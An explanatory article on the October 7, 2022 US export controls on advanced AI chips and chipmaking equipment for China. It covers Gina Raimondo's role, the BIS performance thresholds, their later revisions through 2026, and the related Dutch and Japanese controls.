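# Gina Raimondo and the October 7, 2022 export controls on advanced chips for China

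## How US export controls worked, and how the October 7 rule came about

On October 7, 2022, the US Department of Commerce released a rule that restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, parts for supercomputers, and the machines that make advanced chips. Most earlier US technology restrictions on China had targeted specific companies, above all the telecoms firm Huawei. The October 7 rule covered whole classes of goods, no matter who in China was buying them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule and tightened it in later years.

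Gina Raimondo, a former governor of Rhode Island, was Secretary of Commerce from 2021 to 2025. The Commerce Department controls chip exports because chips are "dual-use" goods, with civilian as well as military uses. A processor that trains a commercial AI model can also simulate a missile's flight. Dual-use goods, software and technology come under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs under a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act. The State Department licenses exports of weapons. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review Commerce's licence applications, as the head of BIS, Under Secretary Alan Estevez, explained in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), a public event at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

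### Fabs, nodes and lithography

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin slice of silicon or a similar material. Machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etch the pattern into the surface to form transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The patterning step is called lithography. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node and labels it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations.

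*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, describes the scale of chipmaking. Production can take two months and thousands of steps, a fab costs billions of dollars, and a single machine can cost more than a hundred million. Only a handful of firms can do each of the main jobs for the most advanced chips, from design software to fabrication. Every high-end chip also has a direct or indirect American link, which gave the US government its leverage.

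### The legal tools

The basic tool is the Commerce Control List, which lists goods, software and technology with a technical description of each. An item's entry determines which destinations require a licence. The October 7 rule added an entry for the highest-performing chips, so a company that wanted to send Nvidia's A100, a processor widely used for AI, to a customer in China had to apply to BIS first.

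The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless there is a special reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, it weighs factors such as the level of the technology, the customers and the applicant's compliance plans. An American toolmaker applying to supply an advanced fab in China would face a presumption of denial if a Chinese company owned the fab, and case-by-case review if Samsung of South Korea did. Published approval rates are a poor guide to how strict the system is. Estevez told the CNAS audience that BIS approved about 67 percent of applications for China, not the 95 percent he had heard others cite, and that companies certain of refusal did not apply.

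An end-use control instead depends on what the buyer will do with an item, so it can require a licence for goods that would otherwise ship freely. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) gave the example of certain electronic items that an exporter could ordinarily send to China as replacement parts without applying for a licence. That exception does not apply if the part is for a supercomputer in China. The control depends on the exporter having "knowledge" of the end use, which leaves room for doubt and wilful blindness. BIS can close this gap by notifying a company directly that particular exports need a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.

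The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports require a licence, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. In 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors and boards to build two supercomputers that US officials believed were used for nuclear weapons work. Estevez objected to the word "blacklist" because BIS can still license sales of less advanced equipment to a listed company.

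Listing a company does little if it can buy the same goods from a factory outside the United States. When the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not US exports, according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made Huawei's chips in Taiwan with American technology, so Washington could forbid the sale. The October 7 rule created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and widened an existing one to cover 28 Chinese organisations already on the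 Entity List.

### From a White House plan to a Commerce rule

Work on the controls began before Raimondo took office. The Wire China reports that incoming officials were told during the presidential transition to start on restrictions for chipmaking equipment. Several came from two bodies that had studied the subject, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. They had concluded that the supply chain had a chokepoint and that the Huawei case had shown how to use it. Former officials describe one of them, Tarun Chhabra, as a key architect of the policy. He was senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy.

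*Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that draws on interviews with former officials, gives the fullest account of what followed. The NSC's technology staff assumed that AI capabilities rise steeply with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. A committee of the government's most senior security officials approved the staff's strategy paper by the summer of 2021, and an initial plan for the controls was ready by the end of the year.

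Carrying out the plan then took until October 2022, largely because the agencies disagreed about how far to go. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted to go further than Commerce, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury, which was the most vocal of the three. Treasury officials thought that China would catch up anyway, that its dependence on American technology gave Washington bargaining power, and that cutting it off would only push Beijing to build its own industry. Chivvis and Hsia write that Raimondo shared this "more liberal view". The NSC side replied that the dependence would not last, because Beijing was already trying to replace American suppliers. President Biden sided with the NSC.

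Accounts differ on when Biden signed off. The Wire China reports that he had done so by early 2022, while Chivvis and Hsia describe debate and industry lobbying that kept delaying a final decision. Perhaps he approved the principle early and left the agencies to argue about exactly what to restrict.

Events in 2022 added pressure to act. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, the United States used the foreign direct product rule against a whole country, as officials had already been planning to do with China. Ana Swanson and Edward Wong reported in the New York Times that senior officials described their plan to American executives that spring. Nvidia was preparing full production of the H100, the successor to the A100, and officials wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with missile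 launches and naval exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a response to the exercises, but that the exercises "clarified" the need to move quickly.

### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

BIS first restricted the chips privately, through "is informed" letters, an instrument it rarely uses, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022). On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it would immediately need a licence to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Nvidia's regulatory filing, quoted in Silicon UK's *US Instructs AMD, Nvidia To Halt AI Shipments To China*, gave the reason as the risk of "military end use".

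The companies publicly disclosed them around September 1. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (McGregor, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, Fortune, 2022). AMD said that it had to stop shipping its MI250 chip to China but expected no material effect on its business (*US restricts Nvidia and AMD sales of AI chips to China*, Silicon Republic). A day after Nvidia's disclosure, the government allowed the exports that Nvidia needed to continue developing the H100, and let the company handle orders through its Hong Kong facility for a year (*Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports*, Bloomberg Law, 2022).

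A letter of this kind binds only the company that receives it and sets no published standard for others to follow. For some weeks, outsiders therefore saw restrictions on two companies but no policy that explained them. The full policy became clear only in October, as Allen noted in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

### Sullivan's speech and the release of the rule

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan explained the reasoning in a speech at a technology summit in Washington on September 16. He said the United States had long been content with a "relative" advantage in key technologies, on a "sliding scale" that kept it a couple of generations ahead. He announced a different aim for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips: "we must maintain as large of ..." (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He also said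 the measures against Russia had proved that export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as prevent the spread of technology.

Under a sliding scale, the limit on what China may buy rises as American chips improve, whereas Sullivan's aim allows the limit to stay fixed while the gap widens. When a questioner at the CNAS event asked Estevez whether the chip threshold would move up over time, he called it a floor and said he expected to keep it. The technical reason for the change, according to Chivvis and Hsia, was that officials believed enough older chips, working together, would soon match the computing power of the newest ones for training AI, so a lead of two generations no longer guaranteed much.

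BIS released the rule three weeks after the speech, without first taking public comment. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal first. BIS also chose not to use a separate procedure for emerging technologies, which would have included a comment period, citing the urgency of countering China's actions. It published the text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on October 13 and took comments until December 12, by which time every part of the rule was in force. Estevez maintained that most of the rule was not a complete shock to industry, but The Wire China reports that it surprised Nvidia, even after the August letter.

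Raimondo's subordinates presented the rule. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), includes statements from Estevez, from Thea Kendler, the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, and from Matthew Axelrod, the head of export enforcement, but none from Raimondo. Estevez described the rule as part of a review of China policy that he had announced to Congress in July. Kendler explained the details at a public briefing on October 13. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), she said the purpose of the measures was to achieve what Sullivan had called for in September, so Commerce itself traced the rationale to the White House.

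Raimondo's clearest contribution was her choice of Estevez, a career Pentagon official who had been its chief logistician and its second-ranking weapons buyer. He said at the CNAS event that she recruited him partly because he looked at exports from a national security perspective, and that her guidance was "Go protect national security." He also said that he did not consult the department's trade officials before acting, and that nobody had asked him to balance security against trade. His account seems hard to reconcile with Chivvis and Hsia's description of Raimondo as one of the more liberal voices. A secretary can argue for a narrower rule inside the government and still tell her staff to enforce the outcome firmly, but Estevez was also speaking in public as her appointee, three weeks after the rule's release. He said she and Sullivan were among those who called allied governments to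 win matching controls. Neither The Wire China nor Chivvis and Hsia name her among the people who designed the rule.

The rule had two halves, and BIS brought them into force in stages. One half dealt with advanced chips, the computers containing them and items for Chinese supercomputers, with performance thresholds meant to catch only the most powerful products. The other dealt with chipmaking. It covered certain manufacturing equipment, supplies for China's more advanced fabs, parts for Chinese makers of chip tools, and the work of "US persons", a category that covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. The restrictions on equipment and fabs applied from October 7, the day BIS released the rule. Those on US persons followed on October 12, and the controls on chips and supercomputers on October 21. Kendler confirmed that until October 21, a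 computer maker that had received no letter could still ship machines containing the restricted chips to China without a licence.

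## The limits on AI chips and supercomputers

The chip half of the October 7 rule rested on a new entry in the Commerce Control List, numbered 3A090. BIS required a licence to send a chip to China, including Hong Kong, if the chip met both of these conditions:

- its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, was at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s); and
- its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to at least 4,800.

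Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A chip that processes 16-bit numbers can often process twice as many 8-bit numbers in the same time, so a limit on operations alone would give the same hardware two different scores. Multiplying by the bit length removes the difference. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

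The Bureau of Industry and Security added technical notes that closed off some ways to understate a chip's power. Exporters had to use the chip's theoretical maximum, taken from the highest figure in the maker's manuals or brochures. If a chip's link had been slowed but the buyer could reprogram the chip to restore the speed, they had to count the full speed. But they did not have to count traffic between a processor and its memory towards the 600 GB/s threshold. They could also leave out the higher processing speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip saves time by skipping zeros.

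### Why the test had two conditions

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips. Each chip does part of the calculation, and the chips must repeatedly exchange results before continuing. A fast processor with a slow link therefore spends much of its time waiting. A chip in a network switch moves data quickly but calculates little. The chip limits applied only to chips that were fast at both calculating and moving data, which singled out those suited to large clusters and left most others alone. Kendler told the October briefing that BIS had drafted the measures to apply only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers then in existence.

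NVIDIA lists the A100's top speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 8-bit figure, 624 trillion, gives the same result. The chip's main link to other processors runs at 600 GB/s. The A100 exceeded the computing limit by 4 percent and met the interconnect limit exactly, which suggests that BIS set the limits with this chip in mind.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which it began offering in China in late 2022. The A800 had the same computing power as the A100, and so the same score of 4,992, but its link ran at 400 GB/s. This was below the interconnect threshold, so 3A090 did not apply.

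Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale the same month the rule came out, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score of about 5,280 is higher than the A100's, but it connects to the rest of the computer at only 64 GB/s, about a tenth of the limit, so an exporter could send it to China without a licence under 3A090. This result makes sense for gaming, but less sense for AI work that fits on one card or a few, where the speed of the link hardly matters.

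A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers and circuit boards that contained even one controlled chip. One commenter asked BIS to exempt machines with only one such chip, but BIS refused because buyers could then obtain the chips by ordering them inside larger products.

### What counted as a supercomputer

The rule's end-use control for supercomputers in China applied to many chips and parts that 3A090 did not cover. It applied at every stage, from a supercomputer's development and installation to its maintenance and repair. An exporter could therefore ship an A800 to an ordinary customer without a licence, but needed one if it knew that the chip was going into a large enough machine.

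The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system theoretically capable of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second on numbers with a fractional part. The volume is equivalent to 400 racks, each 4 feet by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high, covering 6,400 square feet of floor.

Each A100 delivers 9.7 trillion 64-bit calculations per second with its ordinary circuits, or 19.5 trillion with its specialised ones. Reaching 100 petaflops would therefore take about 10,300 chips at the first rate or 5,100 at the second. The smaller number is probably the better guide, because the definition uses the theoretical maximum. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, 5,100 chips fill about 160 racks, which fit well within the volume limit.

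The volume limit means that the definition depends on a system's density as well as its total computing power. A 150-petaflop system spread evenly over 100,000 cubic feet exceeds the 100-petaflop limit in total, but it falls outside the definition because any 41,600 cubic feet of it holds only about 62 petaflops. If the same building held twice the computing power, that figure would rise to about 125 petaflops and the system would meet the definition. A note to the definition allows the measured space to include gaps between racks and adjacent floors, so stacking the machine over two storeys would not avoid the control. Spacing the racks far enough apart could avoid it, but would make the connections longer and slower.

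A supplier can rarely measure a Chinese customer's machine room. Kendler advised companies that had public information about a customer's computing power, but none about its floor space, to ask BIS. The agency forecast 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the new chip and computer controls, but only five from the end-use control that covered supercomputers and fabs.

Kendler also called the threshold "exascale", which is wrong by the usual measure. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit calculations, and at that precision the threshold is 100 petaflops, or a tenth of an exaflop. The term fits better at the lower precision common in AI, where 5,100 A100s would reach about 1.6 exaflops at 16 bits. Kendler did not say whether she meant lower-precision calculations.

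### Chips made in Taiwan, and the 28 organisations

TSMC makes Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan, so a chip could go through a Taiwanese server maker to a customer in Shanghai without entering the United States. The new foreign direct product rule for advanced chips covered such sales. It applied to a chip or computer that exceeded the new limits if it was made with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was, and if the seller knew that it was going to China or into another product bound for China. TSMC's advanced fabs depend on American tools, so an A100 from Taiwan needed the same US licence as one from California. The server maker also needed a licence if it built the chip into a machine for a Chinese customer. BIS published a model certificate that suppliers could use to tell their customers about a product's origins, but companies that signed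 it still had to do their own checks.

The same rule applied to Chinese chip designers that relied on foreign fabs. For example, a Shanghai company that used American software to design a processor above the limits needed a US licence to send the design out of China to a fab in Taiwan. If it had no licence, US law barred the fab from producing the chip. BIS justified this by pointing to earlier cases in which chips designed by Chinese organisations had ended up in military programmes.

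The change was wider for the 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. A foreign company now needed a licence to sell them almost any chip or computer made with the specified American technology, however far below the 3A090 performance limits.

The 28 Chinese organisations included seven national supercomputing centres, several universities with military links, and the processor designers Phytium and Hygon. Others, such as Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, made surveillance or AI products. BIS applied a presumption of denial to most licence applications to supply them. For five of the AI companies, it kept a few exceptions, including case-by-case review of items for detecting and treating infectious disease.

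### The A800, the H800 and the October 2023 revision

In 2023 Nvidia used the A800's approach again for its newer generation of chips. The H800 kept the H100's AI computing power, with a score of about 15,800, but its link ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900. The A800 and H800 both complied with the rule, although Raimondo later rebuked companies for redesigning chips in this way.

The weakness was that cutting a chip's link speed reduced its usefulness for training by a much smaller proportion. Suppose a cluster of A100s spends a fifth of its time exchanging data. With A800s, the exchange takes 50 percent longer, but the whole job takes only 10 percent longer. Under the same assumption, replacing H100s with H800s makes the job take 25 percent longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by letting the chips calculate while they communicate, and buyers can make up the rest by using more chips.

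The Bureau of Industry and Security considered 43 sets of comments before publishing *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* in October 2023. The document similarly reported that chips below the original limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It did not name the A800 or the H800, but the new test covered both. The revision took effect on November 17, 2023.

The new version of 3A090 dropped the interconnect condition. BIS said in one reply to commenters that it had kept the condition, but the new limits do not use it. BIS also replaced the old computing score, because companies had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". The new score, total processing performance, still multiplies speed by bit length but comes with clearer instructions for counting operations. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to put a chip under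 the strictest tier of control.

| Chip | Approximate computing score | Interconnect speed | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No licence | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 64 GB/s | No licence | Advance notice to BIS |

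If BIS had limited only total performance, companies could have used another workaround, selling customers more chips that each scored below 4,800. BIS therefore added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring as low as 1,600 fell into the strictest tier if its density was at least 5.92. The A100 measures about 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0. A chip of the same design at half the size would score about 2,500, but its density would be the same, so it would still need a licence.

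BIS also created a second, less strict tier for less powerful data-centre chips. It covered chips with a density under 5.92 that either scored between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A seller could export these chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for any objection, unless the buyer was military.

Because the interconnect condition no longer kept gaming cards outside the controls, BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if they scored under 4,800. The RTX 4090 scored higher, so it fell under the notification procedure.

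The revision also extended the licence requirement beyond China to dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using restricted chips in data centres abroad. It asked cloud providers to comment on the use of such data centres but did not yet restrict remote access to them.

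### The limits as of late 2026

The second Trump administration has relaxed the controls on some chips. In December 2025, the president announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

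These chips still need a licence, and case-by-case review comes with conditions:

- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export.
- The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

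Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China do not qualify for case-by-case review, and more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. But the ceiling for case-by-case review is more than four times the 4,800 that Estevez had called a floor in 2022. Jeffrey Kessler, his successor at the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement that controls should change with technology and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem".

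The administration has meanwhile tightened the rules for Chinese companies outside China. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 licence requirement covers companies headquartered in China even when they are located elsewhere. BIS filed a new rule on remote access on November 16 and put it into force on November 19.

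Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms of the rule. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s. Linked data centres count together. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

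The administration says it aims to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments while still promoting American technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI, attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Treasury's role is a reversal from 2022, when its officials were the most vocal opponents of broad chip controls.

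Data centres that already provide this much computing to these companies must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk restrictions on future chip supplies. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19.

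## The limits on chip factories and US persons, and the Dutch and Japanese controls

BIS used the chipmaking half of the October 7 rule to try to stop China from making the chips it could no longer buy. BIS placed separate controls on tools, fabs and toolmakers, and limited the activities of US persons.

### Tools, fabs and toolmakers

The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled tools through a new entry in the Commerce Control List, 3B090, which named eleven kinds of deposition equipment. These machines lay thin films on a wafer, such as the metal that connects transistors. The bureau defined each kind by what it could do. One item covered machines that deposit cobalt by electroplating. Another covered machines that use tungsten or cobalt to fill openings less than 40 nanometres wide, and more than five times as deep as they are wide, without leaving gaps. An exporter needed a licence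 to send any of these tools to China, whatever chips the buyer made.

Kendler told the October briefing that only the United States produced these tools, but some companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that foreign suppliers sold some of them. They also said that for more than two decades chipmakers had used tungsten tools fitting one of the descriptions, at nodes of 90 nanometres and above. In October 2023, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* dropped one of the eleven items and narrowed several others from tools "capable of" an advanced process to tools "designed for" it. It also added many other kinds of equipment and extended the controls to all countries under a US arms embargo.

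The control on fabs covered any item under US jurisdiction, down to a screw, if the exporter knew that it was for chipmaking at a fab in China that produced any of the following:

- logic chips, which process data, with non-planar transistors or at a node of 16/14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less (half the distance between repeated features); or
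- NAND, which keeps data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers.

In a non-planar transistor, the part that carries the current rises from the wafer's surface, often as a thin fin. The control covered a logic fab if it met either test.

In 2022, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had some fabs mass-producing 14-nanometre logic chips and others working at 28 nanometres and older nodes. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the 14-nanometre fabs faced a presumption of denial on all American equipment, including general-purpose tools. The 28-nanometre fabs could still buy general-purpose tools but not the eleven listed kinds. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, so its suppliers needed licences in both cases, but BIS reviewed most applications for ordinary tools case by case.

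The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), posted on October 28, used the same two nodes to explain what counted as one fab. If a company made 14-nanometre chips in one building and 28-nanometre chips in another on the same campus, the buildings were separate facilities and the control covered only the first. If both production lines shared a building, the control covered the whole building.

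A supplier that did not know what a fab made needed a licence for any chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology on the Commerce Control List. Companies asked BIS to publish a list of restricted fabs, because two exporters could investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions. BIS replied that it would add fabs to the Entity List as it identified them, but that exporters would still have to check the rest. It also said the control would affect Chinese companies less if they were open about their capabilities.

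The control on toolmakers covered any item under US jurisdiction that would help to develop or produce chipmaking equipment, or parts for it, in China. BIS set no node threshold because many tools work at both old and new nodes and because it wanted to keep China from replacing American suppliers. The control also applied to items for Chinese companies building machines for 28-nanometre fabs.

This control also affected companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not meant to restrict. American and allied toolmakers bought parts from Chinese workshops, and the rule cut off American supplies to those workshops. A company that exported parts for crystal pullers, the machines that grow silicon for wafers, told BIS that its engineers had been advised to stop all work. BIS issued letters allowing some of this trade to continue, and in 2023 it agreed that the control was "overbroad".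 It removed items not named on the Commerce Control List, such as ordinary screws and tubing, from the control and let American and allied toolmakers keep using Chinese suppliers for less sensitive parts until the end of 2025.

### What Americans could no longer do

A Japanese machine with few American parts can fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but an American who repairs it is still subject to US law. The October 7 rule therefore required US persons to get a licence before they "supported" an advanced Chinese fab with foreign goods that the equipment controls could not cover. Support meant shipping the goods to China or moving them within it, facilitating a shipment, or servicing equipment already there.

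The legal basis for the limits on US persons was the control of weapons of mass destruction. The Export Control Reform Act provides for controls on what US persons do in connection with a short list of dangers, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence, but the list does not include repairing commercial chip tools. Earlier controls of this kind had generally applied only when a person knew that the work contributed to one of the listed uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's "military-civil fusion" policy, which aims to remove barriers between civilian and military industry, made this hard to know. It therefore used the rule to notify all US persons that support for advanced chipmaking could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, since advanced chips can help model nuclear explosions and missile flight.

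This reasoning depends on what a class of chips could do, not on evidence about a particular fab. The limits applied equally to a plant making 128-layer memory for phones and one supplying a weapons laboratory. One company pointed out in its comments that no allied government had told its citizens that work on advanced chips could in itself support weapons of mass destruction.

Suppose an American engineer services a Japanese tool that falls outside the EAR. Under the original rule, the need for a licence depended on the fab:

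- At a fab the engineer knew to be advanced, servicing any tool required a licence.
- At a fab the engineer knew to be older, no licence was needed unless the tool matched one of the eleven kinds in 3B090.
- At a fab whose node the engineer did not know, a licence was needed if the tool matched any description in the chipmaking sections of the Commerce Control List. These sections describe much ordinary equipment as well as the most advanced.

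BIS expected the limit on US persons to produce about five extra licence applications a year, but its effect on staff was much larger. On October 12, the day the limit took effect, the Dutch lithography company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, directly or indirectly, until further notice. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting equipment at Yangtze Memory, China's main NAND producer, and were withdrawing staff from its fab. The controls on American goods also contributed to some of these withdrawals.

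In its October 28 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the limit on US persons to those who authorised a shipment, delivered the goods or serviced them. An American manager in Tokyo needed a licence to approve a delivery to an advanced fab, but administrative and clerical work, such as booking the freight, did not require one. This helped office staff more than engineers. The law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) that "virtually any type of direct support for servicing" by a US person remained prohibited.

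The 2023 revision went much further, exempting individual Americans from the limits on US persons if they worked for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries, unless a Chinese company owned a majority. BIS said this would give allied companies less reason to avoid hiring Americans, and that allied governments had, or might adopt, suitable controls of their own. The revision also allowed servicing of the listed tools at fabs known to make only older chips.

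| Fab in China | October 2022 rule | After the 2023 revision: engineer works for a Japanese toolmaker | After the 2023 revision: engineer works for a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Older | No licence, unless the tool is of a kind in 3B090 | No licence | No licence |
| Unknown node | Licence for listed kinds of tool | No licence | Licence for listed kinds of tool |

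### Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea made a large share of their memory chips in China, and Taiwan's TSMC had a fab in Nanjing. BIS reviewed licence applications for such plants case by case. Shortly after the rule came out, it also gave Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment. In its October guidance, BIS confirmed that such authorisations existed but did not name the companies or publish the terms.

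The exemption let foreign fabs continue but did not settle how far they could advance. At a CSIS event in February 2023, Estevez said the government would probably set "a cap on the levels that they can grow to in China". In October 2023, BIS named Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end users", which gave them open-ended permission to receive specified equipment. The revision that month also introduced a presumption of approval for other licence applications to supply allied companies' fabs.

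The second Trump administration withdrew the open-ended permissions at the end of 2025 and replaced them with annual approvals for 2026. The Korean companies and TSMC could keep their fabs running, but they again needed US approval each year.

### Why the rule needed allies

The eleven kinds of tool in 3B090 did not include lithography machines. The United States could not withhold these in the same way because American companies did not lead the market. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the main lithography machines. ASML was the only maker of machines using extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which print the finest patterns. The Dutch government had blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, but ASML still sold China its next most advanced type, immersion machines. These use deep ultraviolet light, with a layer of water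 between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail.

Washington also feared that Dutch and Japanese companies would replace the American suppliers it had removed from the market. CSIS estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The shorter estimate assumes that foreign companies could quickly develop machines they had previously found unprofitable, which is open to doubt. But exclusive access to the Chinese market would have given them a reason to try, and the new machines could then have competed with American machines elsewhere.

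Many companies later said BIS should have sought an agreement with allies before acting. According to CSIS, it acted first because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because Washington wanted to show allies that it would make sacrifices itself before asking them to do the same.

Agreement through the usual forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was unlikely because any member can block a change to its common list of dual-use goods, and Russia is a member. The existing list also did not cover immersion machines. It covered lithography tools with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or a smallest printable feature of 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres. Under the list's formula, the smallest feature is the wavelength multiplied by 0.35 and divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of the angle over which a lens gathers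 light. For a typical immersion machine, this is 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, which is above the limit. The formula does not account for multiple patterning, in which a fab prints a layer in several passes to produce finer features.

### The talks and Raimondo's part in them

US officials had consulted allies before October, but the Dutch and Japanese governments had not agreed to adopt similar controls. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that her country would not copy the American measures one for one. Estevez and the NSC's Tarun Chhabra travelled to the Netherlands for talks that month. Biden met the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Sullivan led the final round of talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington, and they reached an agreement on January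 27.

The governments announced nothing, which CSIS attributes to fear of Chinese retaliation. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because some details remained unsettled. CSIS's sources confirmed that the allies had agreed to restrict advanced lithography equipment and to stop their companies from replacing American suppliers.

Raimondo supported the talks, but the White House led the decisive meetings and her deputies did the travelling. In early November she told CNBC that she expected Japan and the Netherlands to "follow our lead". In December she called Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, to ask for cooperation on the controls, and she met him in Washington the following month. Estevez also said at CNAS that she was among those calling allied governments.

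### The Dutch and Japanese rules

Japan's rule took effect on July 23, 2023. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry added 23 items to its control list: eleven kinds of deposition equipment, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The new items included immersion lithography machines, which were not yet on the American list. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but the procedures were simpler for 42 countries and regions. China was not among them, though the ministry said it was not targeting any particular country.

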